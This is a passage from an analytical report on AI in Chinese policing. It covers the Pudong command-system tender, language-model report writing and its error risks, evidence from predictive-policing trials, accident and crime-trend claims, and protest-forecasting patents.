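The Pudong police describe each model in a single sentence that does little more than require the supplier to provide it. They don't specify what kind of model should produce the warnings, what data it should learn from, or what share of its warnings should be right. They do set precise targets for speed and reliability, but a supplier could meet these with warnings that are no better than chance. With 200 simultaneous requests, searches of the system's own database must take no more than two seconds on average. The system must also work 98 percent of the time, which allows about a week of downtime a year.

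The schedule leaves little time for anything sophisticated. The supplier has one month to study what the police need and two more to finish development. It must provide at least 17 developers on site, and that minimum gives it 34 developer-months for 127 modules, or about a week of one person's time for each. The supplier will almost certainly adapt software it already has, because it could not build 17 forecasting models from scratch and check them against later events in that time.

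Other parts of the tender suggest that many of the models may be simple. Officers can create a patrol "model" themselves by choosing a type of incident, a type of venue and a time of day, and the system updates the results daily or weekly. They can also set up a "risk pocket", which is really a saved search. An officer enters keywords, an area or a phone number, and the system regularly adds the incidents that match. Warnings about events and objects can be filtered by the number of calls. The following rule would fit this design, although the numbers in it are made up:

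flag an address if it has had at least 3 dispute calls in 30 days.

If the woman has already called twice this month, her third call triggers a warning. This rule doesn't need AI, and any officer can understand why the warning appeared. It is also sensible, because an officer who knows about the earlier calls will probably take the threat more seriously. Until someone tests a more complicated model against the rule, a police chief may be better off with the rule.

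But such a rule doesn't predict much. The woman reported the threat and the petrol herself, so a warning about them only keeps a serious call from getting lost among minor ones. A warning about a missing person with a mental disorder likewise comes after the person has disappeared. The place warnings are closer to forecasts because they use past incidents to direct future patrols, however well that works. A system that gets its information about people mostly from emergency calls is also unlikely to detect a man who plans an attack, tells nobody and has never been the subject of a complaint.

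### A more ambitious warning model

Zhang and Cai, the Huawei and Guangdong police authors, propose a system that would go beyond counting calls by arranging events into a chain and analyzing it with a modified Transformer, the type of neural network behind most language models. The neighbor's chain might consist of a noise complaint in March, a quarrel in April and a threat in May. A Transformer can take the other events into account when scoring each one, so the threat can get a higher score than it would have without the earlier trouble.

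The system also uses contrastive learning, as image search does, here to teach the model to distinguish chains that look alike but carry different risks. To make the system fast enough for daily use, Zhang and Cai compress the model and train a smaller model to imitate a larger one.

The paper's title refers to "large models", but a system like this can produce a risk score without generating text. So when Chinese police or vendors say that a large model issues warnings, they may not mean a chatbot.

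The paper reports better accuracy, response time and interpretability than traditional methods, but its abstract gives no figures. Accuracy is also a poor measure of warnings about rare events. If one dispute in 10,000 ends in a killing, a model that never issues a warning is right 99.99 percent of the time.

### From a warning to an officer

Each morning, command room staff go over the previous day's incidents and risks. At midday they check what officers have done so far and adjust the afternoon's work, and in the evening they review the whole day.

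Software labels incidents and can send them to the responsible unit automatically. In the example, the local police station assigns the call to an officer, who gets it on his phone, confirms that he has received it, visits the neighbor and reports back. His supervisors can make him redo the task if they aren't satisfied with the result. The system also counts overdue tasks.

For patrols, the map shows which stops are high, medium or low risk and highlights those due for a visit within two hours. The software recommends a route, which officers can edit.

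Much of the system monitors the police themselves. One module, the joint command platform, has 11 functions. Three warn of flooding, severe weather and unusual crowd flows. The other eight check on patrols, for example by detecting when officers stand in one place too long, leave their area or switch off their body cameras. Another module ranks officers by how many homes they visit and how many disputes they mediate. Fang similarly suggested at the Beijing conference that iFlytek's software could monitor officers for misconduct.

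This may well be the part of the system that works best, because a location signal is enough to show whether a patrol car stopped where it should have. But it could also damage the data that the warnings depend on. The system scores police stations partly on how many dispute calls they get relative to their population and a baseline. A station can improve its score by settling quarrels early or by recording fewer of them. If the woman's first two calls are never entered in the database, the third won't trigger a warning. Officers ranked by visits likewise have a reason to make many short ones, and reports of "visited, no problem" won't help anyone judge which neighbor is dangerous.

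### Where the language model sits

The tender is vague about the technology in most of the modules that might use a language model.

| Task | Technology in the tender |
|---|---|
| Finding people and objects in incident records | "NLP", type not specified |
| Issuing the listed warnings | Not specified |
| Sending incidents to units | "AI" that recognizes labels, type not specified |
| Writing situation reports | A large model that retrieves police data |
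| Writing analysis reports on individual matters | Text generation from a template, with past reports as training data |
| Answering officers' questions by phone | Not specified, but with a knowledge base |

The situation report is the clearest case. Suppose a commander types, "Compare last week's disputes in Huamu with the week before."

1. **Interpreting the request.** The software identifies the place, the period, the statistics and the format that the commander wants.
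2. **Getting the data.** It retrieves the relevant incidents and figures from the police databases.
3. **Finding background material.** It searches a separate store of information and adds the useful passages to the model's instructions. Engineers call this retrieval-augmented generation, or RAG. It lets the model work from current police material as well as what it learned in training.
4. **Writing.** The language model drafts the text according to a template and to instructions that define its role and limit what it may write.
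5. **Delivery.** The software converts the draft into the right format and makes it available to read or download.

The police can also schedule reports, which the system then produces and distributes at regular intervals without a new request.

Officers use the question-answering tool on their phones and can rate its answers. The system keeps every exchange for later replay. The tender doesn't specify what the knowledge base contains. If it holds only laws and manuals, the tool is a convenient reference book, but if it also holds incident records, an officer outside the neighbor's door could ask the tool about him in plain language.

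In Pudong, the language model's clearest use is writing about incidents and warnings. The tender doesn't assign it to produce the warnings. The tender doesn't name a model, but it requires the software to run on Chinese-made servers, operating systems and databases, which makes a Chinese model likely.

Command rooms may use models from DeepSeek, a Chinese company. Organizations can run these models on their own computers, so police can keep case files on their internal network. *DeepSeek Use in PRC Military and Public Security Systems* (Cheung and Lau, 2025), a Jamestown Foundation article, describes police trials in which the models combine case data, write incident reports and advise officers in the field. It concludes that most of these uses are still pilots and that police mostly use DeepSeek for drafting documents and other basic tasks.

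That fits the Pudong tender, but there is little evidence for it. Cheung and Lau's source for the point about drafting is Pei's *The Sentinel State*, published in 2024, before the 2025 deployments their article describes. They also cite Chinese articles on policing and security that credit DeepSeek with much more, including the ability to find emerging trouble spots from traffic, online behavior and population data. They don't report results from any police force that has tried this.

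### Invented facts

A language model that writes reports can do harm even if it doesn't predict crime, because commanders act on reports and language models sometimes invent facts. A model produces text by repeatedly choosing a likely next word, so if information is missing, it may supply something that merely sounds right.

Police reports follow a formula, so a language model can easily invent a figure that looks normal. Suppose one station's figures for the earlier week have not arrived. The template still has a place for the weekly change, and the model might fill it with "disputes fell by 12 percent." A commander who has read dozens of similar reports would have no reason to doubt it.

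The best protection against numerical errors is to not have the language model do the arithmetic. A database query can count the disputes, ordinary code can calculate the change, and the model can write the sentence that presents the result. A second program can then compare every number in the draft with the original figures. The report should include a note wherever data is missing.

The Pudong police want the supplier to program the basic statistics separately and to put limits on the model's output. But they also want the RAG step to "supplement and correct" missing or irregular data. This is fine if it means adding a district name to an incomplete address, but dangerous if it means estimating how many disputes there were last week. The tender doesn't distinguish between the two or require values filled in by software to be marked in the report.

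Checking the numbers won't catch every mistake. If the commander uses "Huamu" to mean the whole subdistrict but the software takes it to mean one police station's area, every figure in the report may be accurate but cover the wrong area.

Even a low error rate adds up. Pudong has more than 60 police stations. Suppose 60 of them each get one report a day with 40 factual statements, and 1 percent of the statements are wrong:

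- Wrong statements per day: 60 × 40 × 0.01 = 24
- Chance that a report has no errors: 0.99⁴⁰ ≈ 67%
- Reports with at least one error: about 20 of the 60

The 1 percent is an assumption, and the calculation treats errors as independent. A good model with proper checks could do much better. Most errors would also be too minor to affect anyone's plans, such as a slightly wrong percentage.

Errors about people are more serious. If an analysis report wrongly states that the neighbor has a conviction for arson, the officers at his door may treat a frightened man as a dangerous one. The tender lets police attach these reports to the instructions they send to stations, so officers could receive the invented conviction along with their orders. The tender also calls for past reports to be used as training data for the report writer. An uncorrected error could then influence later reports, and an officer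 who finds the same claim in two of them may take the second as confirmation of the first.

Officers can edit an analysis report before they export it, which is a safeguard if they have time to compare the draft with the files. The tender doesn't mention any such check for the scheduled situation reports. Linking each sentence in a report to its source record would help. The police ask for something similar for risk labels, which officers should be able to trace to the model that produced them, but not for reports.

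### A workaround or a new commander?

Mei calls the national AI program a "workaround" for a fragmented bureaucracy, and in Pudong that is almost literally true. Many of the ready-made searches use robotic process automation, in which software operates other programs much as a person would. Officers store their logins for other police systems so that the software can use them, and they can apply to use a colleague's access rights. An officer who still can't get into a database has to ask a special team of colleagues to look up the answer and send it back, though the new system makes this faster.

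Mei also warns that the AI program may create new vulnerabilities while trying to remove old ones. Some could come from Pudong's design. Software that operates another program can fail when someone redesigns that program's screens. An intruder who gets into a system full of stored logins may be able to reach several databases at once. A faulty label can now affect more than 60 stations instead of one.

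Weber (2025), in *China's AI-Powered Surveillance State*, thinks the change goes much further. Police already manage public security from command centers, using AI-sorted data on screens. He writes that human officers would use that data to command and coordinate units, but improved language models are taking over this "back-end" role. In his account, AI can increasingly run the whole cycle of police work, from gathering information to planning, commanding and patrolling. He also expects a national digital command center soon.

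The two accounts differ most on how far the government has overcome fragmentation. Weber writes that technology has made massive data integration possible within cities, across provinces and even nationwide. Mei writes that the bureaucracy remains divided despite its new platforms. The tender supports Mei. Officers using the new command system planned by a rich district of Shanghai would still need a special team to search some databases for them, and an AI commander would also lack direct access to those databases.

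Weber is right that some command work is moving to software. In Pudong, the system would send out incidents, recommend routes and detect when a patrol strays, work a supervisor might otherwise do. But much of this needs only fixed rules and a map, and the tender doesn't assign any of it to a language model. People would still draw up the rosters, approve requests and decide whether an officer had dealt with a case properly.

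Other cities may already automate more than Pudong plans to. With a small technical change, a language model that writes the morning report could also suggest the midday orders. If the suggestions were usually sensible, a busy commander might soon approve them without reading them closely. The model would then be making many of the commander's decisions, even though nobody had decided that it should.

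## Can the systems forecast street crime and traffic accidents?

Software can identify places where burglaries and car thefts are more likely. In a trial in Los Angeles, the places it chose had nearly twice as much crime as those chosen by human analysts. But more than 99 percent of its choices had no crime during the shift the forecast covered, and it is much less clear that patrolling them made the city safer. Traffic accidents ought to be easier to forecast, but Shanghai's traffic police describe hardly any software for doing so, although they want to.

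Pudong's tender doesn't specify how its system should rank patrol stops by risk, so the supplier may well use one of the older methods below. These methods need little more than the times and addresses of past incidents.

### Hotspots and aftershocks

To make a hotspot map, an analyst divides a district into squares, counts the past burglaries in each one and marks the squares with the most. The result depends heavily on the period counted. A map of the past three days reacts quickly, but a single chance burglary can put a square near the top. A map of the past year is steadier but slow to show a run of burglaries that began last week.

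A self-exciting model combines the two. It treats burglaries a little like earthquakes, which make further tremors nearby more likely for a while. Burglars do sometimes return to a street they know. Mohler, Short and colleagues (2015), in *Randomized controlled field trials of predictive policing*, used a model of this kind for squares of 150 by 150 meters. For each square,

expected rate = background rate + the sum, over recent crimes, of *k* × e^(−*w* × days since the crime),

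where *k* is the addition right after a crime and *w* sets how fast it fades.

Suppose a square has a background rate of 0.02 burglaries a day, or about seven a year. Each burglary adds 0.15 a day at first, and the addition decays at a rate of 0.5 a day. If there was one burglary two days ago, the rate is now

0.02 + 0.15 × e^(−0.5 × 2) = 0.02 + 0.055 ≈ 0.075 a day.

That is nearly four times the background rate. Even at that rate, the chance of a burglary over a whole day is only about 7 percent, so an officer who waits there will most likely see nothing. A week after the burglary, the rate is back to about 0.025 per day.

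Over time, each burglary in this example leads to 0.15 / 0.5 = 0.3 further ones on average, so the chain dies out. If that average were 1 or more, the chain could go on indefinitely.

Nobody records which burglaries are aftershocks, so the computer has to estimate this. It starts with rough values for the background, the addition and the decay, then calculates the probability that an earlier crime triggered each later one. If another burglary happens on the second day in the example, the probability that it was triggered by an earlier one is 0.055 / 0.075, or about 73 percent. The computer uses these probabilities to improve the three values and repeats the process until they stop changing. The model works only with places and dates and does not identify burglars.

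### What happened in Los Angeles

Mohler and colleagues tested their model with police in Los Angeles and in Kent, England, between 2011 and 2013. The software and a crime analyst each marked 20 squares on a map for every shift. To measure accuracy alone, the researchers counted the crimes inside each map's squares on days when officers hadn't received that map.

| Method | Maidstone, Kent | Sevenoaks, Kent | Southwest Los Angeles |
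|---|---|---|---|
| Random squares | 0.1% | 0.1% | 1.0% |
| Map of the past 3 days | 2.9% | 3.0% | 1.8% |
| Map of the past 7 days | 6.2% | 3.5% | 2.9% |
| Crime analyst | 6.8% | 4.0% | 2.1% |
| Self-exciting model | 9.8% | 6.8% | 4.7% |

The model did best in all three places, and it saved the analysts up to four hours of work a day. But part of its advantage may have come from using a year of data rather than from modeling aftershocks. Its squares in Southwest Los Angeles changed little. The next day 97 percent were the same, and a month later 62 percent were, while the analyst there kept 27 percent from one day to the next. A simple map of the past year might have done nearly as well as the model, but the hotspot maps in this comparison covered only three or seven days.

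The researchers also ran a field trial in three Los Angeles divisions. On each of 510 test days, a random draw decided whether officers got the software's map or the analyst's, and the officers didn't know there were two kinds. The software's squares contained 4.2 percent of the burglaries, car thefts and thefts from cars, compared with 2.2 percent for the analysts' squares. The 4.2 percent amounted to 81 crimes in about 8,700 squares, counting each square once per shift, so fewer than one in 100 of the software's predictions was correct.

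The trial is famous for a 7.4 percent reduction in crime. Mohler and colleagues got this figure by comparing days when officers spent more time in the squares the software selected with days when they spent less. An extra 1,000 minutes was associated with about one fewer crime. At average patrol levels, this came to 4.3 fewer crimes a week in each division than the 58 expected without these patrols.

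The random draw, however, determined only the map, not the amount of patrol time. Officers visited the squares when they had time to spare, and they had less of it on days with many crimes. More patrol time would therefore tend to coincide with less crime even if the patrols had no effect. The same problem should affect days with the analysts' maps, when the relationship was about half as strong and not statistically significant. But the difference between the two estimates is only about 0.8 times its standard error, well below the ratio of about 2 usually required for statistical significance.

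A more direct test is to compare crime on days when police used the software's map with crime on days when they used the analyst's. In the trial's counts, Foothill averaged 5.6 crimes a day with either map, and Southwest averaged 8.4. North Hollywood averaged 8.7 with the software's map and 8.9 with the analyst's. Overall, crime was about 1 percent lower on the software's days. The uncertainty is several percentage points, so the software may have had a modest benefit that the trial was too small to detect.

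The 7.4 percent figure estimates the effect of the patrols compared with no prediction-based patrols at all, but CrimeSolutions, a US Justice Department website, presents it as a statistically significant improvement over patrols based on the analysts' predictions. Two of the seven researchers had co-founded PredPol, a company that sold crime forecasts to police, and three more were on its board of advisors. Their accuracy results are still convincing, partly because they published enough numbers for others to check the weaker claim about crime reduction.

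### Shreveport and Plainfield

Police in Shreveport, Louisiana, tried a different model in 2012. It used past property crimes, juvenile arrests, calls about disorder and the season to estimate the chance of at least one property crime in each 400-foot square during the next month. The map showed squares with a chance of 40 to 60 percent in orange and those above 60 percent in red. Three districts received these maps, while three similar districts used maps of recent crimes. Both groups could pay officers overtime to target property crime, so the experiment mainly tested whether a forecast was better than an ordinary hotspot map.

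RAND's evaluation of the Shreveport experiment (2014) found no statistical evidence that crime fell more in the districts using predictions than in the control districts. With only six districts, the experiment could have missed a real effect. The police also never held the planned monthly meetings for commanders to agree on tactics, and the hours they put in fell by more than 60 percent by the end.

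Two districts under one command had 35 percent less property crime than their comparison districts in the first four months, but the difference didn't last. Officers there patrolled in dedicated cars that didn't answer routine calls, and they questioned neighbors after a burglary in a square marked on the map. The third district did neither and saw no significant change. The extra work may therefore explain more of the early difference than the map does.

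The Markup's *Predictive Policing Software Terrible At Predicting Crimes* (2023) compared 23,631 forecasts from 2018 for Plainfield, New Jersey, with later crime reports. The forecasts came from PredPol, later renamed Geolitica, and officers mostly ignored them, which made them easier to check. Fewer than 100 matched a reported crime of the predicted type, place and shift. The success rate was below 0.5 percent overall and 0.1 percent for burglary.

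The software issued about 80 forecasts a day for a few types of crime, but residents never reported more than 22 crimes of all types in a day. Even if all 22 had matched a forecast, nearly three-quarters of that day's forecasts would have been wrong. Plainfield's police captain, David Guarino, told The Markup that the department rarely used the software, if at all, and got rid of it. Geolitica planned to close at the end of 2023.

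The low success rate alone doesn't show that Plainfield's forecasts were worthless, since the Los Angeles software was right less than 1 percent of the time and still beat both chance and the analysts. Judging Plainfield's forecasts would require knowing how many crimes the same number of randomly placed squares would have caught.

Success rates also depend on how long a period the forecast covers. Shreveport's red squares had a 60 percent chance of a crime within a month, which sounds far better than any result from Plainfield or Los Angeles but is only about a 1.5 percent chance in any 12-hour shift. A police chief can use the monthly figure to decide which street needs better lighting, but not when to send a patrol.

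These tests are eight to fifteen years old and come from the United States and England. Newer software may well be more accurate, but street crime would be harder to forecast in China because recorded cases are rare there. Chinese police filed 307,000 cases of theft, robbery and fraud in the first half of 2026, according to Xinhua's *China sees further gains in public safety as criminal cases fall* (2026). That is an average of about 0.6 cases a day in each of the country's roughly 2,800 counties and urban districts. If police in an average county patrolled 20 squares per shift and 4.7 percent of these crimes fell in those squares, as in Southwest Los Angeles, they would get one correct forecast about every five weeks.

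A busy district of Shanghai would do much better than this average, and the 307,000 figure excludes minor thefts that police handle as public-security violations. But many of the crimes it does count have no useful location. The Star (2026) reported that Chinese police solved 258,000 telecom and online fraud cases in 2025, and street patrols can't prevent fraud committed by phone from places such as Myanmar.

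### Forecasting accidents

Collisions depend on things police can measure, such as junction layout, traffic volume, weather and light. They also don't move to another street in response to a patrol, as burglaries might.

A forecast usually starts with similar roads. Suppose that junctions of a certain type and traffic volume average 4 injury collisions a year, and that one of them had 10 last year. Some of those 10 were probably bad luck, so the best estimate for next year is somewhere in between. If an analyst gives 60 percent of the weight to the junction's own record, the forecast is

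0.4 × 4 + 0.6 × 10 = 7.6 collisions.

That is about 0.02 collisions a day. If heavy rain doubles the risk, the chance of a collision on a day of heavy rain is about 4 percent. The police still can't know which day a collision will happen, but they can lower the speed limit when it rains or repaint the turning lane, and a wrong forecast does little harm.

If police install a smart camera at this junction after the bad year, collisions will probably fall from 10 to about 7.6 even if the camera does nothing. Anyone relying on a simple before-and-after comparison would wrongly credit the camera with a 24 percent improvement.

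Shanghai's traffic police list accident "analysis and prediction" among the aims of a 2026 upgrade to their traffic enforcement system. They want warnings and preventive measures for accident-prone stretches of road. But the functions they specify don't include a separate model for forecasting accidents, and they set no target for how many accidents such a model should predict.

The function closest to forecasting is a report generator, in which a large language model would analyze traffic data, identify accident hotspots and trends in violations, and write up the results. The police also want to rate vehicles, drivers and transport companies by risk. This could be useful, since a haulage company with many violations and old trucks may well have more crashes. But these ratings would be forecasts about companies and drivers, and wouldn't show which road needs attention.

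Congestion gets far more detail. Software would learn how traffic at each junction normally changes over the day and make short-term forecasts. A DeepSeek language model would then suggest signal changes, such as keeping the northbound light green for 10 seconds longer. For some of these functions, the police would score its suggestions by how closely they match what traffic officers do in the same situation. This would teach the model to imitate officers, including any bad habits. For changes to the order of the signal phases, the police would instead run a traffic simulation and reward suggestions that keep the cars moving.

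Congestion is well suited to forecasting because rush hour comes back every day and the software gets feedback on its predictions within minutes. A junction with a few collisions a year provides almost no such feedback.

One of the more promising safety functions in the upgrade uses a simple rule to compare two databases rather than forecasting anything. It would flag every truck that passed its safety inspection but wasn't recorded by any roadside camera in Shanghai from the day before the inspection to the day after. In such cases, another vehicle was probably inspected in the truck's place. Flagging these trucks could help get one with bad brakes off the road before it hits anyone.

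Xinhua's examples of police technology also mostly involve detection. The agency reports that software in Lu'an, a city in Anhui province, spots distracted drivers and alerts officers on the road (Li and Zhu, 2026).

### Has AI made China safer?

*Beijing Review* called AI a main driver of China's safety, citing a 12.8 percent fall in criminal cases in 2025. The fall is probably at least partly real. According to the national prosecutors' annual work report, arrests fell by 11.7 percent and prosecutions by 13.9 percent that year. This is weak confirmation, because prosecutors get most of their cases from the police. The public security ministry's announcement of a record low in homicides for the first half of 2026 is stronger evidence, because homicides are harder to leave out of the statistics than petty thefts.

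The timing doesn't fit the claim about AI very well. Criminal cases fell by 25.7 percent in 2024, according to Xinhua's *China sees 25.7-pct drop in criminal cases in 2024* (2025). The fall in 2025 was half as large, although police had more of the new equipment by then. In the first half of 2026, the fall was 16.5 percent. If AI were the main cause, one would expect the decline to grow as the equipment spread, unless some other cause was fading at the same time.

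Yang (2026), in *Nation's crime rate touched record low last year*, reports that in 2025 serious violent crime fell by 4.7 percent, abductions by 40.7 percent, and theft, robbery and fraud by 21.2 percent. This breakdown doesn't show why crime fell either, because cameras could have deterred thieves, but mobile payments could also have left them with less cash to steal.

Crime also fell sharply in other countries. In the United States, violent crime fell 9.7 percent and murder 18.1 percent in 2025, Axios' *FBI* (2026) reports. Police in the Philippines recorded 12.4 percent fewer "focus crimes", according to GMA News' *‘Focus crimes’ down 12.40% in 2025*. The three countries count different offenses, so the percentages aren't directly comparable, but crime can fall this much without China's surveillance network.

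Chinese officials give other reasons for the fall in crime. Zhang Rui's (2026) National Business Daily report on a ministry briefing describes campaigns to settle disputes and deal with petitions, along with 1,744 investigations into organized crime. Li and Zhu mention a joint operation by China, the United States and the United Arab Emirates that closed nine fraud centers in Dubai and led to 276 arrests. Any of these could have reduced crime without new cameras.

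Isolating the effect of AI would require comparing places that have the systems with similar places that don't have them yet. Suppose theft fell by 15 percent in counties with the new software and by 12 percent in comparable counties still waiting for it. The software could then account for about 3 percentage points of the decline, provided that crime had been following the same trend in both groups beforehand. China is unusually well suited to this kind of study because thousands of local governments are buying similar systems at different times. The ministry could also use a lottery to decide which of the counties that want the upgrade get it first.

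A reliable test of these systems would have to measure crime in a way that doesn't depend on the police departments being judged. Surveys of victims and hospital records of injuries would work better than case counts, which a department can reduce by filing fewer cases.

The official claim is most plausible for fraud. Jiang Guoli, who heads criminal investigation at the ministry, said that software looks for signs such as repeated video calls from strangers and sends warnings to local police. Officers spoke to 2.9 million people in person in the first half of 2026 to dissuade them from paying, and recorded telecom fraud fell by 15.6 percent. It is unknown how many of the 2.9 million would have paid without a visit. The ministry could estimate this by comparing people whose risk scores were just high enough for a visit with people whose scores were just too low, since the two groups should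 be almost identical except for the visit.

### Patrols that create their own evidence

A forecasting system learns from police records, and its forecasts influence where police go next. This can make a wrong forecast look right.

Two streets might each have ten offenses a week. Victims report three on each street, and a patrol discovers four more on whichever street it visits, perhaps drug use or drinking in public. If the patrol starts on the first street, the police record seven offenses there and three on the other. The software then recommends the first street for the next week, with the same result. After a year, the map shows more than twice as much crime on the first street, although both streets had the same amount. If the police checked the forecasts against their own records, the software would appear to have picked the right street every week.

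The usual reply is that the loop occurs only when the software learns from crimes that patrols discover. If it learns only from crimes that victims report, it counts three a week on each street in the example, wherever the patrol goes. Police learn of burglaries and car thefts mostly from victims, and the Los Angeles field trial covered those crimes. Officers in the trial made more arrests at the places the software chose, but no more than expected given the higher crime rate in those places.

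This reply is good but incomplete. Shreveport's model was also trained on juvenile arrests, which depend directly on where officers are and whom they stop. Pudong's system gets most of its data from emergency calls, so it should be less affected by police activity, but Pudong's police also want to connect it to records of past offenders.

Victims' reports are also incomplete. In the United States, victims reported fewer than half of violent and property crimes in 2022, according to The Markup. An earlier government study found that Black, Latino and lower-income victims were more likely to report a crime than white and better-off ones. A forecast based on reports will therefore underestimate crime in wealthier areas, even if patrols don't influence the data. In a Chinese city, a forecast could instead underestimate crime where migrant workers live if they hesitate to call the police.

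The Markup (2021) found that PredPol's forecasts fell disproportionately on low-income, Black and Latino neighborhoods. Researchers had suggested a different version of the algorithm, but the company's chief executive said it would "reduce the protection provided to vulnerable neighborhoods with the highest victimization rates". He has a point if the forecasts are accurate and officers treat people well, but if the forecasts are inaccurate, residents are stopped and searched without being better protected.

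Effective patrols can also distort the records in the opposite direction. If officers scare burglars away from a street, it will look safe, and the software may send the officers elsewhere too soon. In Southwest Los Angeles, 4.7 percent of crimes fell inside the software's squares when officers didn't have the map, and 3.9 percent when they did. The difference is small enough to be due to chance, but it is consistent with the patrols deterring some crimes. Mohler and colleagues suggest feeding patrol times and locations into the model so that it can account for their effect. Police could also send a small share of patrols to randomly chosen streets, which would show what the software is missing.

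### What a language model could add

A self-exciting model uses the type, time and place of a crime and ignores nearly everything else the victim told the police. A language model could recover some of this from the call notes. Suppose two burglaries in the same week look unrelated on the map, but the notes for both mention a thief who climbed a drainpipe to an open balcony. If the language model tags both with the method of entry, the forecasting model can raise its risk estimate for nearby buildings with drainpipes and balconies instead of for the whole block.

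Shanghai's traffic police have specified a tool that could do the tagging. An officer types the name of a tag, and a language model writes a definition. The software applies the definition to past incidents, and the officer corrects it until the results look right. The software then tags every new incident automatically. Tagging could be as useful for accident reports as for crime reports, since details such as low sun blinding a driver rarely fit into a standard form.

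The tags could distort forecasts as soon as the police start using the software. If officers used to file attempted burglaries under "other" and the language model tags them as burglaries, recorded burglaries will jump. The forecasting model would treat that jump as a real increase in crime. To prevent this, the police would have to run the same tagging software over several years of old records before using any of them for forecasts.

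The police can easily test whether the tags help by making two sets of forecasts for the same months, one with the tags and one without, and counting how many later crimes each set captures with the same number of squares. The gain may be small, because even perfect notes on a burglary describe only one burglary, and most squares will have none.

Instead of using a statistical forecast, a commander could also ask a chatbot where the next burglary will be. The chatbot could give a sensible answer if it had the incident records and used them to run a forecasting model. Without the records, it would have to rely on general knowledge about burglary and might suggest ground-floor flats near a main road, advice any patrol officer could give.

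## Can the systems forecast protests?

Police can find out about many protests a day or so in advance, because protesters have to tell each other where and when to meet. Police can also use cameras to detect a crowd while it is still small. Predicting a week ahead where people will protest is much harder, and in a recent test on roadblocks in Bolivia, software did only a little better than guessing.

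### How common protests are

Freedom House's *China Dissent Monitor* (2026) recorded 846 protests and other acts of dissent in China between April and June 2026, and 15,820 since June 2022. The American organization collects reports from the news, civil society groups and Chinese social media. Homeowners led 36 percent of the protests between April and June, workers 24 percent and rural residents 18 percent. Many of these disputes are very local. In Baoding, for example, residents gathered outside a county Party office over the fees and conduct of their property-management company.

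The 45 percent year-on-year drop in the latest count of dissent events is poor evidence that surveillance is working. In February, China's internet regulator told platforms to remove content that "incites negative feelings", and Freedom House estimates that protest posts on Douyin, the Chinese version of TikTok, then fell by half. Freedom House had recorded 1,392 dissent events in the third quarter of 2025, the sixth quarter in a row with a year-on-year increase.

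The 846 events are therefore a minimum. Across about 2,800 counties and urban districts over 91 days, they average one protest per county every 300 days, or every 150 days if half of the protests went unrecorded. A forecast that someone will protest somewhere in China tomorrow is useless, though practically certain to be right, and a forecast of a protest in a particular county tomorrow will nearly always be wrong unless the police have specific information.

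### A crowd that is forming

In December 2025, the Fujian Police Academy published a patent document for a system that detects "potential mass incidents", which include protests, strikes and riots. According to the China Media Project, the system feeds an AI model data from sound sensors, cameras and official reports, and flags an incident as soon as it starts to develop. If the system misses one, it reviews the video and sound recordings to improve its detection.

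Suppose 30 building workers gather outside a developer's sales office over unpaid wages. A camera can count them, but the count alone doesn't distinguish them from 30 people waiting to view a flat. Chanting would be a clue that they are protesting, and so would a report that morning about unpaid wages at one of the developer's sites.

Some invented numbers show why it helps to combine these signals. Say that one in 1,000 groups of this size is a protest, that chanting is 20 times as common at protests as in other groups, and that a recent report of a dispute is 25 times as common. The odds of a protest are then roughly

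1/1,000 × 20 × 25 = 1/2,

which is a probability of one in three. Either signal alone would leave it below 3 percent. The calculation assumes that the signals are independent, so the real gain would be smaller if, for instance, noisy neighborhoods also produced more reports.

A system that forecasts protests should learn both from the protests it misses and from the harmless crowds it wrongly flags. Police can find most of the misses, because they usually hear about a protest sooner or later. But a system corrected only for its misses would become more and more sensitive, and would eventually raise alarms for weddings and football fans.

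The system would detect a protest that has already begun, however small. A patent also doesn't show that anyone has built or bought the invention. Zhejiang Dahua's *Abnormal person gathering early warning method and system and related device* (2020) covered a similar idea, using the example of people gathering near a major event after losing money in illegal fundraising. A patent database now lists it as inactive. The China Media Project calls it an open question whether the newer systems will be fully deployed.

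### A gathering that people are planning

To get a warning before anyone arrives, police need to know what people are saying or where they are going. Several recent patents draw on this kind of information. The China Media Project lists these among others:

| Applicant | Date | Data | Purpose |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inspur Software Technology | July 2024 | Grid workers' reports | Finding patterns in local incidents |
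| Fujian Jieyun Software | January 2025 | Video and audio from the authorities | Warnings based on "negative sentiment words" and dispute trends |
| Sichuan University | March 2025 | Video, social media and sensors | Real-time incident warnings for grid workers |
| Henan Songshan Laboratory | April 2025 | Social media, government records and video | Tracking "focus groups" such as migrant workers and parolees |
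| Zhejiang Post & Telecom | June 2025 | Mobile phone locations | Predicting residents' behavior and social risks |

A private company in Shenzhen also proposed using one of Meta's Llama language models to look for "negative sentiment" on social media. The proposal's main examples are natural disasters and urban infrastructure, but the same design could also be used to monitor political anger.

Sentiment is a weak sign that people are about to gather. A message such as "Meet at the sales office at nine and bring your contract" contains no negative words, while thousands of homeowners may complain bitterly about their fees and stay at home. *From Seasonality to Semantics* (Vargas Sainz and Berón Curti, 2026) describes an earlier study of Twitter during the Arab Spring in Egypt that supports this. The study found that protests followed an increase in posts that explicitly anticipated them, but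 it found no significant link between protests and the general volume of political activity. A language model could be more useful than a list of angry words because it can recognize a plan even when the writer avoids the word "protest".

Phone locations could show an unusual number of people heading for the same place. This would be most informative if the police already knew that those people shared a grievance. Chinese police already track the phones of individual dissidents to keep them away from government offices, according to Weber. Grid workers' reports could give earlier warning. If a grid worker reported that a building site had stopped paying wages, the police would know which site to watch, but not whether or when the builders would protest.

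The best evidence for this kind of forecasting in China is old. In *Why Does China Allow Freer Social Media?*, Bei Qin, David Strömberg and Yanhui Wu used 13.2 billion posts from the microblogging site Weibo, dated 2009 to 2013, and found that most protests could be predicted one day in advance. That result doesn't measure how many warnings would have been false, which a police chief with a limited number of officers also needs to know.

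People have had more than a decade since then to learn what gets a post deleted. Freedom House found that two-thirds of 2,970 Douyin posts about protests from the second half of 2025 were gone. Organizers may therefore have moved to private groups, where outside researchers can't follow them but the police sometimes can. Censorship may also make forecasting harder for the police. Even if they can still read a deleted call to protest, they can't see how many people would have replied that they were coming.

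### Unrest next week

Vargas Sainz and Berón Curti tried to forecast whether protesters would block any of six major roads in Bolivia on each of the next seven days. They turned newspaper headlines into embeddings, averaged them for each day, giving more weight to headlines about roadblocks, and combined the result with a model of weekly and yearly patterns. They tested the system on 1,762 days, each time training it only on information available before the forecast.

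Its AUC was 67.7 percent one day ahead and 57.8 percent seven days ahead, compared with 50 percent for guessing. A simple model that used only the record of past roadblocks had higher AUCs, at 70.4 and 60.6 percent. Forecasts that used the headlines without the seasonal model were close to useless, with AUCs mostly between 44 and 51 percent.

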